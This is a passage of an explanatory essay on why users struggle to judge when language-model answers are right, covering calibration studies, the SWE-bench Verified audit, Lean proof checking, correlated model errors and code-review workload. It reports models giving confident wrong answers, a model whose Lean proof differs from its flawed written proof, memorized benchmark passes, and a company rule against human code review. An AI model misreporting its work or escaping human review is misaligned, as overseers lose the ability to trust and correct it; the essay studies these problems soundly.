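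In medicine, people can also fail to use a model's right answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used a language model to help them identify what might be wrong in ten medical scenarios and decide what to do about it. They did worse at both tasks than the models did alone, and no better than people who used their usual resources.

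The models' errors can't explain this gap, because the same models did better without the users. Some users may have left out important symptoms, and others may have received the right suggestion and ignored it. The experiment measured only people's final decisions, so it can't by itself show how often they doubted a right answer or accepted a wrong one. A patient who ignores a correct warning to seek urgent care may be in as much danger as one who accepts false reassurance.

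## Does experience with a model teach users when to trust it?

Most people in these experiments used a model for a single session. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day sees thousands of answers and could in principle learn which kinds tend to be wrong. This works with many other tools. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driving system that always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, so the driver knows when to take over.

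Users can learn from experience when to trust a model only if they find out about at least some of its errors, and if future errors resemble past ones closely enough for users to predict them.

### From one answer to the next

Nobody can try every question on a model, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how they do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, in subjects such as mathematics, law and logic.

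For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. When expectations did change, they changed in fairly regular ways. BERT, a small language model the researchers trained on the judgments, predicted with an AUC of 0.81 whether someone's expectations would change. It estimated that a wrong answer changed expectations 46% of the time and a right answer 32% of the time. For example, a wrong answer to an easy question about colours was likely to change people's expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a right answer was not.

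Conclusions that would be sensible about a person can be wrong about a model. After seeing a correct answer to an economics question, participants became more confident that the model would solve a simple arithmetic problem. Llama-2, a model from 2023, answered the economics question correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of the players' positions in one story about a football match but not in another that was almost identical.

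A more capable model can therefore have a lower success rate in practice. The success rate in use is

$$\sum_x h(x)\,t(x),$$

where h(x) is the share of a user's questions that are question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 otherwise. A standard test uses the same h for every model, but users choose their questions according to what they think the model can do.

Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Suppose the first model's user gives it 100 arithmetic questions, and all the answers are right. The second model's user assumes the model can do all three subjects and gives it 100 questions in each. Only 200 of the 300 answers (67%) are right. This user gets twice as many right answers as the first, but also 100 wrong ones, which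 may matter more if mistakes do serious harm.

The researchers then compared eight real models, using BERT's estimates in place of people's expectations. A model scores higher, on a scale from zero to one, when expectations are high for the questions it gets right and low for those it gets wrong. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, for a user who relies on a model that seems at least 50% likely to be right. It had the worst, 0.379, for a user who requires 99%, where wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones.

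However, the best score at the 99% threshold was only 0.392, so the evidence that GPT-4 was worse for cautious users is weak. Still, the results suggest that GPT-4's greater ability didn't make its errors easier to anticipate. An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), also found that people expected an AI system's different abilities to be closely linked, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

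### Errors on easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether models fail mainly on hard questions, as people might expect. They studied 32 models from 2020 to 2023, including OpenAI's GPT series and Meta's Llama series. The tasks included addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical jobs such as putting a patient's medicines in alphabetical order. The researchers estimated each question's difficulty from how often people expected the average person to get it wrong.

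The models made more errors on harder questions, so difficulty was a useful guide. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which a model could be trusted completely. No Llama model answered even 60% of the easiest questions correctly. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, though it was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty.

The later models also avoided fewer questions, and GPT-4 almost never avoided one. Many of the answers they gave instead were wrong. Much of what the researchers counted as avoidance in the early models was text that made no sense as an answer, so it didn't necessarily mean that a model had detected a question it couldn't answer. But users could at least see that such text was useless. Models were also only slightly more likely to avoid harder questions, so getting an answer didn't show that the question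 was within a model's abilities.

The researchers also asked people to judge the models' answers. Participants rarely accepted wrong answers to easy addition problems and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. They accepted wrong answers to other kinds of questions more often, even easy ones.

All these models are now old. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), the outside expert Pablo Haya Coll tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and found that it did much better where GPT-4 had failed. Another outside expert, Andreas Kaltenbrunner, doubted that many people use language models for anagrams or addition. According to AlphaGalileo's press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, the researchers found that the problems persisted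 in o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhou and colleagues published dozens of examples of such errors from these and other models, but they called the examples anecdotal, and the examples don't show how often the errors occurred.

Nobody seems to have repeated either of these studies in full on models from 2025 or 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", because they do well on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) similarly warns researchers that a model may define a metaphor correctly but fail to recognise one in a text, which would be easy for a person who knew the definition.

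Human judgments of difficulty can still help predict when a model will be wrong. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether models could predict the outcomes of scientific experiments. The models did better on experiments that human experts rated as easier and more feasible to predict, but the models' own confidence did not separate their right predictions from their wrong ones. An expert may therefore have a fair idea of which questions a model will get wrong, but many people use a model because they aren't experts.

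### Learning from errors that people see

People adjust when they see a tool fail often. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 adults in the United States ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five attempts failed, depending on the group, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex.

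Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The rules made it best for them to bid what they thought each attempt was worth. For example, an attempt with a 90% chance of success is worth 45 cents.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Value at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
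| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

As failures became more common, bids fell by only 6 cents, while the calculated values fell by 20 cents. This comparison is rough because participants had to write their own descriptions and may have doubted they could do it well. Some may also have bid less because they disliked risk.

The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more than failures on complex ones. The average bids were 23 cents and 25 cents, respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant. These averages don't show whether people had learned which diagrams to avoid. Someone who had might bid less for those diagrams and more for the others, leaving the average unchanged.

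### Why rare errors teach little

Participants in the diagram experiment saw every failure. With a good chatbot, errors are rarer and users often have to look for them. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time, and a user checks one answer in ten at random. The check always shows whether the answer is right. The chance of at least one wrong answer among 100 is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

An answer is both wrong and checked with a probability of 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.002. The chance that the user finds no errors is therefore

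$$(1 - 0.002)^{100} \approx 0.82.$$

The second figure includes the 13% of cases that had no errors to find. In the remaining 69%, the user received at least one wrong answer but never found out.

The user has checked about ten answers by then, which is too few to learn much about the model. A model that is wrong 10% of the time would pass all ten checks about 35% of the time. By the 95% bound used earlier for software tests, ten checks without an error rule out only error rates above about 26%.

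It takes even longer to learn where the errors are. Suppose 4% of a user's questions are about tax law, and the model gets half of those wrong and everything else right. If the user checks one answer in ten, they will check a tax answer about once in 250 questions and find a wrong one about once in 500. At ten questions a day, they will find one error about every seven weeks.

Users also notice some errors without checking, but mostly implausible ones. Users remember the errors they miss as successes, so they probably overestimate a model's accuracy. Everyday use rarely provides the rewards and immediate feedback that made Shaw and Nave's participants more selective.

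Silent failures also distort people's experience of ordinary software, as they did with Horizon. But users usually learn more from finding one error in a conventional program. If they find an invoice with 19% tax, they have reason to doubt every taxable sale. If they find that a language model got one birthday wrong, they still can't tell which others it will get wrong.

### Expectations from machines and from people

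Before users have much experience with a model, they rely on their experience of other software and of people.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that models imitate experts' citations, clear structure and confident tone, which can lead users to mistake polish for reliability. A model's ability to discuss any subject can also make it seem competent in all of them. Fluency is a better sign of competence in people, because few can talk fluently about kidney disease or contract law without having studied it. The paper adds that people may give too much weight to striking experiences. Someone who has seen a model solve a very hard problem may remember that longer than several small mistakes.

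In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested the effect of a conversational style in a preregistered experiment. McVerry reports that the 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose one prompt from a prepared list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants were more likely to believe it if the assistant was highly conversational.

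Liao and Sundar explain this by people's beliefs about machines. Many people believe that machines lack intuition and a human touch, but a conversational style seems to weaken that belief. Many also believe that AI is always more objective and accurate than people. They may therefore give a friendly chatbot the trust they place in machines without their usual doubts.

Some participants could also verify the information. One version showed only a small warning icon, another had a button that users had to click before continuing, and a third made the button optional. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of the participants who had the option verified the information, but they may have been more suspicious from the start, so the button may not explain all of the difference. Each participant also saw only one answer, so the experiment measured first impressions, not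 whether the effect fades with use.

### Judging a model as a human adviser

Judging a model by the standards of human advice may seem more reasonable than judging it by those of software. Questions to a chatbot are more like questions to an adviser than database queries. Doctors, for example, make mistakes without noticing them, and may give different advice about the same symptoms on different days. Patients still consult them because their advice is usually better than the patients' own guesses. Patients also look at a doctor's qualifications and record, and get a second opinion if the decision is serious.

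On this view, giving up on a model after one mistake is unreasonable. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which people stopped using simple algorithms after minor mistakes and judged them more harshly than human advisers. Someone who treats a model this way may end up with worse advice.

We can judge both a model and a human adviser by how often their advice is right, compared with the alternatives. A model's track record can be easier to measure than a person's, since a company can give every model the same 6,000 questions, as Artificial Analysis does.

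The comparison with human experts fails here because the limits of a model's expertise are harder to judge. An accountant who can explain the tax rules for foreign income can almost certainly add up a client's payslips. Most people know roughly which skills go together in a person, but those skills are less closely linked in a model. People also tend to decline problems beyond their abilities, as Lexin Zhou points out in AlphaGalileo's press release, while the models in his study didn't do so consistently. Some newer models decline to answer more often, so this difference may be shrinking.

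People and models also differ in accountability. The opinion piece *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, in Communications of the ACM, divides trust in a person into judgments of competence, sincerity and care, based on the person's history of keeping and breaking promises. Engineers can test a machine's competence, and customers can ask whether its makers have been honest about it, but the machine can't care about its customers. An accountant who finds a mistake in last year's tax return can call the client, but a chatbot doesn't usually contact users to correct old answers.

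A human adviser who gives bad advice may lose clients, a licence or a lawsuit. When a model gives bad advice, others bear the consequences, as the lawyers did in *Mata v. Avianca* and the airline did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Such rulings give companies and professionals a reason to check a model's answers, but they don't help a user recognise which answers are wrong.

### Safe operating ranges

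People can trust a machine if they know the conditions under which it works. An article in Communications of the ACM gives the example of computer chips, whose manufacturers measure how often errors occur as clock speed increases and then warn customers not to run the chips too fast. The article argues that language models have no safe operating range, because nobody has found limits on prompts that would guarantee answers without hallucinations. It considers an estimated hallucination rate more realistic than a guarantee, and gives about 15% as the lowest rate in early experiments. That figure is of little use now, because rates vary so much between models and tests.

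Chips and models do differ, but the contrast is not absolute, because the Pentium divided some numbers incorrectly even at its approved speed. A more important difference is that customers can read and control a chip's clock speed, which is a single number, while no comparable number shows whether a question is within a model's range.

Pacchiardi and colleagues used statistics to try to find the range of questions that a model answers reliably, for 41 models including three versions of GPT-4o. They trained simple programs to predict, from a question's text alone, whether a model would answer it correctly. A user could then give the model only the questions with a high predicted chance of success. If the program keeps 40 questions out of 100 and the model gets 36 of them right, the model's usable range at a required accuracy of 90% is 40% of the questions.

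Most of the programs predicted success little better than chance, and the best had an AUC of around 0.7. The usable range shrank sharply when the required accuracy rose from 80% to 90%, and it was close to zero above 95%. It was also smaller for a set of questions that the programs hadn't been trained on. The programs were basic, and even the best model answered only 75% of the main set correctly, so better predictors and newer models might have larger ranges. People may not do much better than the programs. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a test in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than by guessing.

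A model's error rate is much easier to measure when its use is narrow. Suppose a company uses a model only to copy due dates from its suppliers' invoices, always with the same instructions. Employees compare 3,000 of the model's answers with the invoices and find no errors. If these invoices are typical, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.1%. The company has a defined task, stated conditions and a measured limit on errors, much as a chip manufacturer does.

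This answers part of the objection. As Rabanser and colleagues note, even a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits. But the test doesn't guarantee that every date is right, and a wrong date would look just like a correct one. The result may no longer apply if a new supplier uses a different layout. It also isn't evidence about other tasks, so it doesn't help someone who asks a general chatbot a new kind of question.

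### When the model changes

Personal experience with a model and formal tests of it both apply to a particular version. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on using language models in psychology, cautions that findings about GPT-4 don't automatically apply to Llama or Claude, and that researchers also need to test whether results hold across versions. The programs that Pacchiardi and colleagues used need a separate record of right and wrong answers for each model. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, how often a model avoided questions also depended on the version.

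Users may not know when a provider replaces the model behind a chatbot or changes its hidden instructions, because the name and appearance can stay the same. Little research seems to exist on how such silent updates affect people's trust, but differences between announced versions show what can go wrong. On Artificial Analysis's test, Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 did. Someone who had learned to rely on Opus 4.8 to abstain would have trusted Opus 5 too much. GPT-6 Astra gave far fewer wrong answers than its predecessor, so people who had learned to distrust the older model might doubt Astra more than they should.

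Users who check answers only occasionally are slow to notice when a model changes. Suppose an update lowers a model's accuracy from 98% to 95%, and the user continues to check one answer in ten. Each answer now has a 0.5% chance of being both wrong and checked, so the chance of finding no error in the next 100 answers is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. The user will probably not notice that wrong answers have become two and a half times as common.

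Updates to ordinary software can also introduce faults, as CrowdStrike's customers discovered. But programmers can usually change one part of a program without changing the rest, while further training of a model can affect answers that nobody intended to change. The company with the invoices can test a new version on the same 3,000 invoices before using it, but people who have learned a chatbot's weaknesses through everyday use rarely have a set of questions with known answers to ask the new version.

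## Which checks expose wrong answers, and what do they cost?

Ordinary software can also lack known answers to test against, as the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker explained in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). People write many programs precisely because they don't know the answer. In other cases they could work it out, but only with an impractical amount of effort. Testers tend to assume they have a test oracle, meaning a way to tell whether an output is right, and Weyuker called programs without a usable one non-testable.

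She also discussed partial substitutes. A second team can write its own version of the program, testers can try simple inputs whose answers they know, or an expert can judge whether the results look plausible. Judging plausibility catches some faulty calculations, such as one that gives a large company total assets of £300, but it works badly for a language model because most of the model's wrong answers look plausible.

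An error comes to light only if something other than the output indicates what is right. Three kinds of automatic check do this to very different degrees:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | The output has the required form | Every fact in it |
| Test | The output is right in the cases tested | Other cases, or the test itself |
| Proof checker | A formal statement follows from the axioms | The match between that statement and what people wanted to prove |

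A format check on a date takes almost no work, but it rejects only impossible dates, as the check in the flight booking form does. If a language model supplies the date, developers can also make the sampling software exclude every token that would break the format. The date then always passes the check, so passing no longer gives any information about whether the date is right.

### Testing code that a model wrote

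Tests can check an answer's content as well as its form. Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that identifies leap years, and the model writes code that accepts every year divisible by four. The function passes tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024. But century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so the function wrongly accepts 2100.

The function is wrong about only three of the 400 years from 2000 to 2399. Ten years picked at random would include at least one of them about 7% of the time. A programmer who knows the rule for centuries would test 2100 first, so a test's value depends heavily on whether its author knows where errors are likely.

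Once the function is part of a booking program, it runs as ordinary software. Sampling affected which code the model wrote, but the finished code gives the same result for the same date every time. The model's error has no effect until someone enters 29 February 2100, a date that does not exist, and the program accepts it without an error message.

If a company asks a model to calculate the tax on every invoice, somebody has to check every answer. If the model writes a tax program instead, programmers can check the program once and use it for a million invoices, though a fault they miss may affect every invoice.

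Ibrahim and colleagues call it overreliance when a programmer accepts generated code that contains security vulnerabilities. They warn that flawed code could disrupt services, especially if an organisation can't identify developers who accept such code uncritically. Having the model write the tests too may not help. If its code treats every fourth year as a leap year, it may add a test that wrongly expects 2100 to be one. The faulty code would pass, and the test would fail if a programmer later corrected the code.

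### Tests that reject right answers

Even tests that experts have reviewed can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of models' programming ability, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the code as it was before the fix, then writes a change. Hidden tests check whether the change solves the problem without breaking the rest of the program, and the model must pass all of them.

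OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems. The company chose them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

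In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, although the description never mentioned that name, so a working solution with a different name failed. In another 26, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one repair had fixed three separate faults, and the tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one. The remaining seven had other flaws.

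The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full set of 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed tests may partly explain the apparent slowdown in progress.

Some models did pass flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce parts of the problems or the original repairs from memory. A pass could therefore reflect memorized information as well as programming skill, which made the scores even harder to interpret.

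The audit was much better suited to finding tests that reject right answers than tests that accept wrong ones. Models tend to pass tests that are too lenient, so problems graded by those tests would rarely have been among the 138.

Finding these flaws took a lot of expert work. Three engineers had already reviewed each of 1,699 problems to choose the 500, a total of 5,097 reviews, and the later audit added at least 828 more.

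### What a proof checker establishes

Mathematics allows a stricter check than testing. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code. A computer then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so persuasive wording can't make up for a missing step. But Lean lets authors mark a gap with "sorry" or add their own axioms, so readers need to confirm that a finished proof relies on neither.

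On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

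Some of OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts contained errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and that two others relied on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI also corrected 14 other manuscripts, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI told reporters that its own audit had found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

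About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs that Lean hasn't checked will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) had been withdrawn or corrected, but the error rate was unknown because nobody had carefully read all the others by then.

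A Lean proof establishes exactly the statement in the code. Suppose someone wants to prove a claim about all prime numbers but mistakenly writes "all prime numbers divisible by four" in Lean. No such numbers exist, so any claim about all of them is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. The proof is correct, but a person still has to notice that it proves the wrong theorem.

The Lean proof can also differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this with the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative if x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the polynomial is 1, but this product is −1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted this correct proof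 even though the written one was still wrong.

They found similar differences in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One step in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean code needs m + 5, so it proves a weaker bound than the paper claims. In another step, the paper and the code differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

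Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Despite the mismatch, a reader who only wants to know whether the main theorem is true can rely on Lean, provided the theorem is stated correctly there, but anyone who wants to reuse the step with m + 4 derivatives still has to check the written argument.

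The paper also proves that no computer program can faithfully translate all mathematical prose into Lean. Like the impossibility proofs about hallucination, this result concerns the worst possible texts, so experts may still be able to compare one particular paper with its code. But it is a reason not to treat a successful Lean check as proof that the translation was faithful.

Without a formal proof, mathematicians depend on expert readers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers the ten research problems the company attempted that February, says correctness is "hard to establish without expert review." After experts had commented, OpenAI judged at least five of its attempts likely to be correct, but reviewers rejected one it had been confident about, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports. In October, OpenAI held back a 1,147-page proof about the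 Yang–Mills theory of particle physics because a committee of five physicists wanted to be convinced first. Reading a proof that long can take far longer than generating it.

### Checking an answer against its sources

Most chatbot answers can't be proved, but many cite sources. A reader can check whether each source exists, supports the claim, and is correct.

A short search is usually enough to check that a source exists. Nobody seems to have checked the sources thoroughly in a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the Australian government. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes apparent AI errors in the report, including references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court.

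Checking whether a source supports a claim takes longer than checking whether the source exists. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues had models answer medical questions with sources, then compared each statement with the pages cited. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support in those pages, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

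An unsupported statement may still be true. For example, a model may give the right dose of a medicine but cite a page that doesn't mention the dose. The reader then has no more evidence for the dose than if the answer had no source, but the link makes it look as though someone has checked. GPT-4o is an old model now, so these rates may be too high for current models.

If a model has to quote the sentence that supports each claim, an ordinary program can search the cited page for those words. This catches invented quotations with almost no effort. It doesn't catch cases where the model has misread a real sentence, so a person still has to compare the sentence with the claim, but they don't have to search a long document for it.

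A claim that matches its source can still be wrong. The source may be out of date, or it may have copied its figure from a mistaken article. If five web pages all took the figure from that article, they count as only one piece of evidence.

### Second answers and second models

A user without a good source can ask for a second opinion. How much this helps depends on how often the second check misses the errors that the first one missed:

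$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

If two checks each miss 10% of errors, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If the second check misses every error the first one misses, together they still miss 10%. If it misses 60% of the errors the first one misses, together they miss 6%.

Asking the same model again is a weak second check because it exposes only errors that vary from one answer to the next, as the tests of semantic entropy showed. Using several copies of a model has the same weakness. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so engineers can't simply multiply the agents' failure rates to estimate how often all of them will fail at once.

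Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and developers differed. One likely reason is that models learn from much of the same text, including its common mistakes.

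Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong. If their errors were independent, the second model would also be wrong on about 10 of the 100 questions the first got wrong, and would pick the same wrong option on about three. Comparing their answers would expose the other 97 errors. But if the same questions tend to be hard for both models, the second might be wrong on 50 of those 100 and give the same wrong answer as the first on 30. Comparing their answers would then miss those 30 errors.

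The comparison still exposes 70 of the 100 errors, which may be well worth the price of a second answer. But the user may become more confident in the 30 errors that remain. The two best models aren't necessarily the best pair to compare, since their errors may overlap more than those of a weaker pair.

A check by a different method is more likely to have different weaknesses. A calculator doesn't share a model's mistakes in arithmetic, for example.

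### How much human reviewers can handle

Programmers have long checked each other's work through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague usually reviews before they are added. AI tools let developers produce these much faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer. (The lead author, Hao He, is not the Horace He who studied repeatable output.)

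The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

Reviews became less thorough as a result:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
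| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, since a good change needs no comment, but reviewers probably did not read twice as much code with the same care.

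Measures of quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that these measures miss many defects. Programmers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, so a silent failure like the leap-year fault would not appear in the figures. The AI reviewers may also have caught much of what people no longer looked for. The study can't show how much unnoticed faults and AI review each contributed to these results.

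Elsewhere, automated review doesn't seem to have helped reviewers keep up. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. Those who used AI to review code reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. This is only a correlation, and developers with the most work may be the most likely to try AI review. Only 9% of the people invited took part, so overworked reviewers may also be over- or underrepresented.

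In the survey, 71% of reviewers said they now focused more on matters such as design and purpose, and 56% said they put more effort into checking whether a change addressed the right problem. AI review can catch many small defects, but deciding whether a program does what people need requires knowing the specification, which colleagues may not have written down.

Organisations disagree about whether people should review this code. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM's instruction to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Guidelines from Debian, which develops a free operating system, require human review of every change for security and responsibility. Rules like StrongDM's depend on tests that catch the errors that matter, and the SWE-bench audit shows that such tests are hard to write. Debian's approach depends on reviewers having enough time to examine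 changes before approving them.

### Prompting people to check

Software can also slow users down before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of doing this with 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). An AI system suggested which ingredient to replace in a meal to make it healthier. Some participants had to make their own choice before they saw the suggestion. Others had to wait for it or click a button to see it.

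People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the system simply gave its suggestion with an explanation. They still accepted some, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more. The system was simulated and wasn't a language model, so the size of the effect may differ with chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues list added friction among the design features that influence how much people rely on a system.

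A company that wants satisfied customers therefore has a reason not to add such steps. Making them optional can limit their effect. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a verification button lowered trust only among the people who clicked it.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose an answer is wrong with probability p, and using a wrong answer causes a loss L. A check costs c and catches a share d of errors, which the user can then correct for free. Without the check, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected cost is c + p(1 − d)L. The check is worth doing if the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to

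$$p \times L \times d > c.$$

Suppose an airline's chatbot drafts replies about refunds, and 2% of them are wrong. Each wrong reply costs the airline £400. An employee can compare a reply with the refund rules in three minutes, which costs £1.50 and catches 90% of errors. The check saves an average of 0.02 × £400 × 0.9, or £7.20 per reply, which is almost five times its cost.

A second check by another employee would cost more than it saves. Only 0.2% of replies are still wrong after the first check, so even an independent second check saves an average of 0.002 × £400 × 0.9 = £0.72 per reply, and it costs £1.50. If the second employee misses the same errors as the first, the second check saves nothing.

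The first check also costs more than it saves if the chatbot's error rate falls below about 0.42%, although each remaining error does as much harm as before. If each error cost £40,000 instead of £400, that threshold would be a hundred times lower.

The detection rate matters as much as the other two factors. If employees have so many replies to approve that they catch only 10% of errors, the check saves £0.80 but still costs £1.50, unless they also spend less time on it. Approving replies without really reading them may then be worse than having no check, especially if customers or managers assume that somebody has read them. False alarms also add to the cost.

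Users rarely know these numbers. An airline can estimate the error rate from a sample of past replies, but somebody who asks a chatbot a new kind of question can only guess at it. The possible loss is often easier to judge, and knowing it may be enough to decide whether to check.

The rule also assumes that whoever spends the time or money on a check benefits from it. This is true of the airline but not of a software project that receives AI-written changes from strangers. The sender may spend a few minutes on a change that takes a reviewer an hour to assess. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey of reviewers in which 60.7% considered low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers at least a minor issue, and 25.9% called them a major problem. Newman and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, requiring contributors to go through an AI review and correct their code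 before submitting it, so that they do more of the work.
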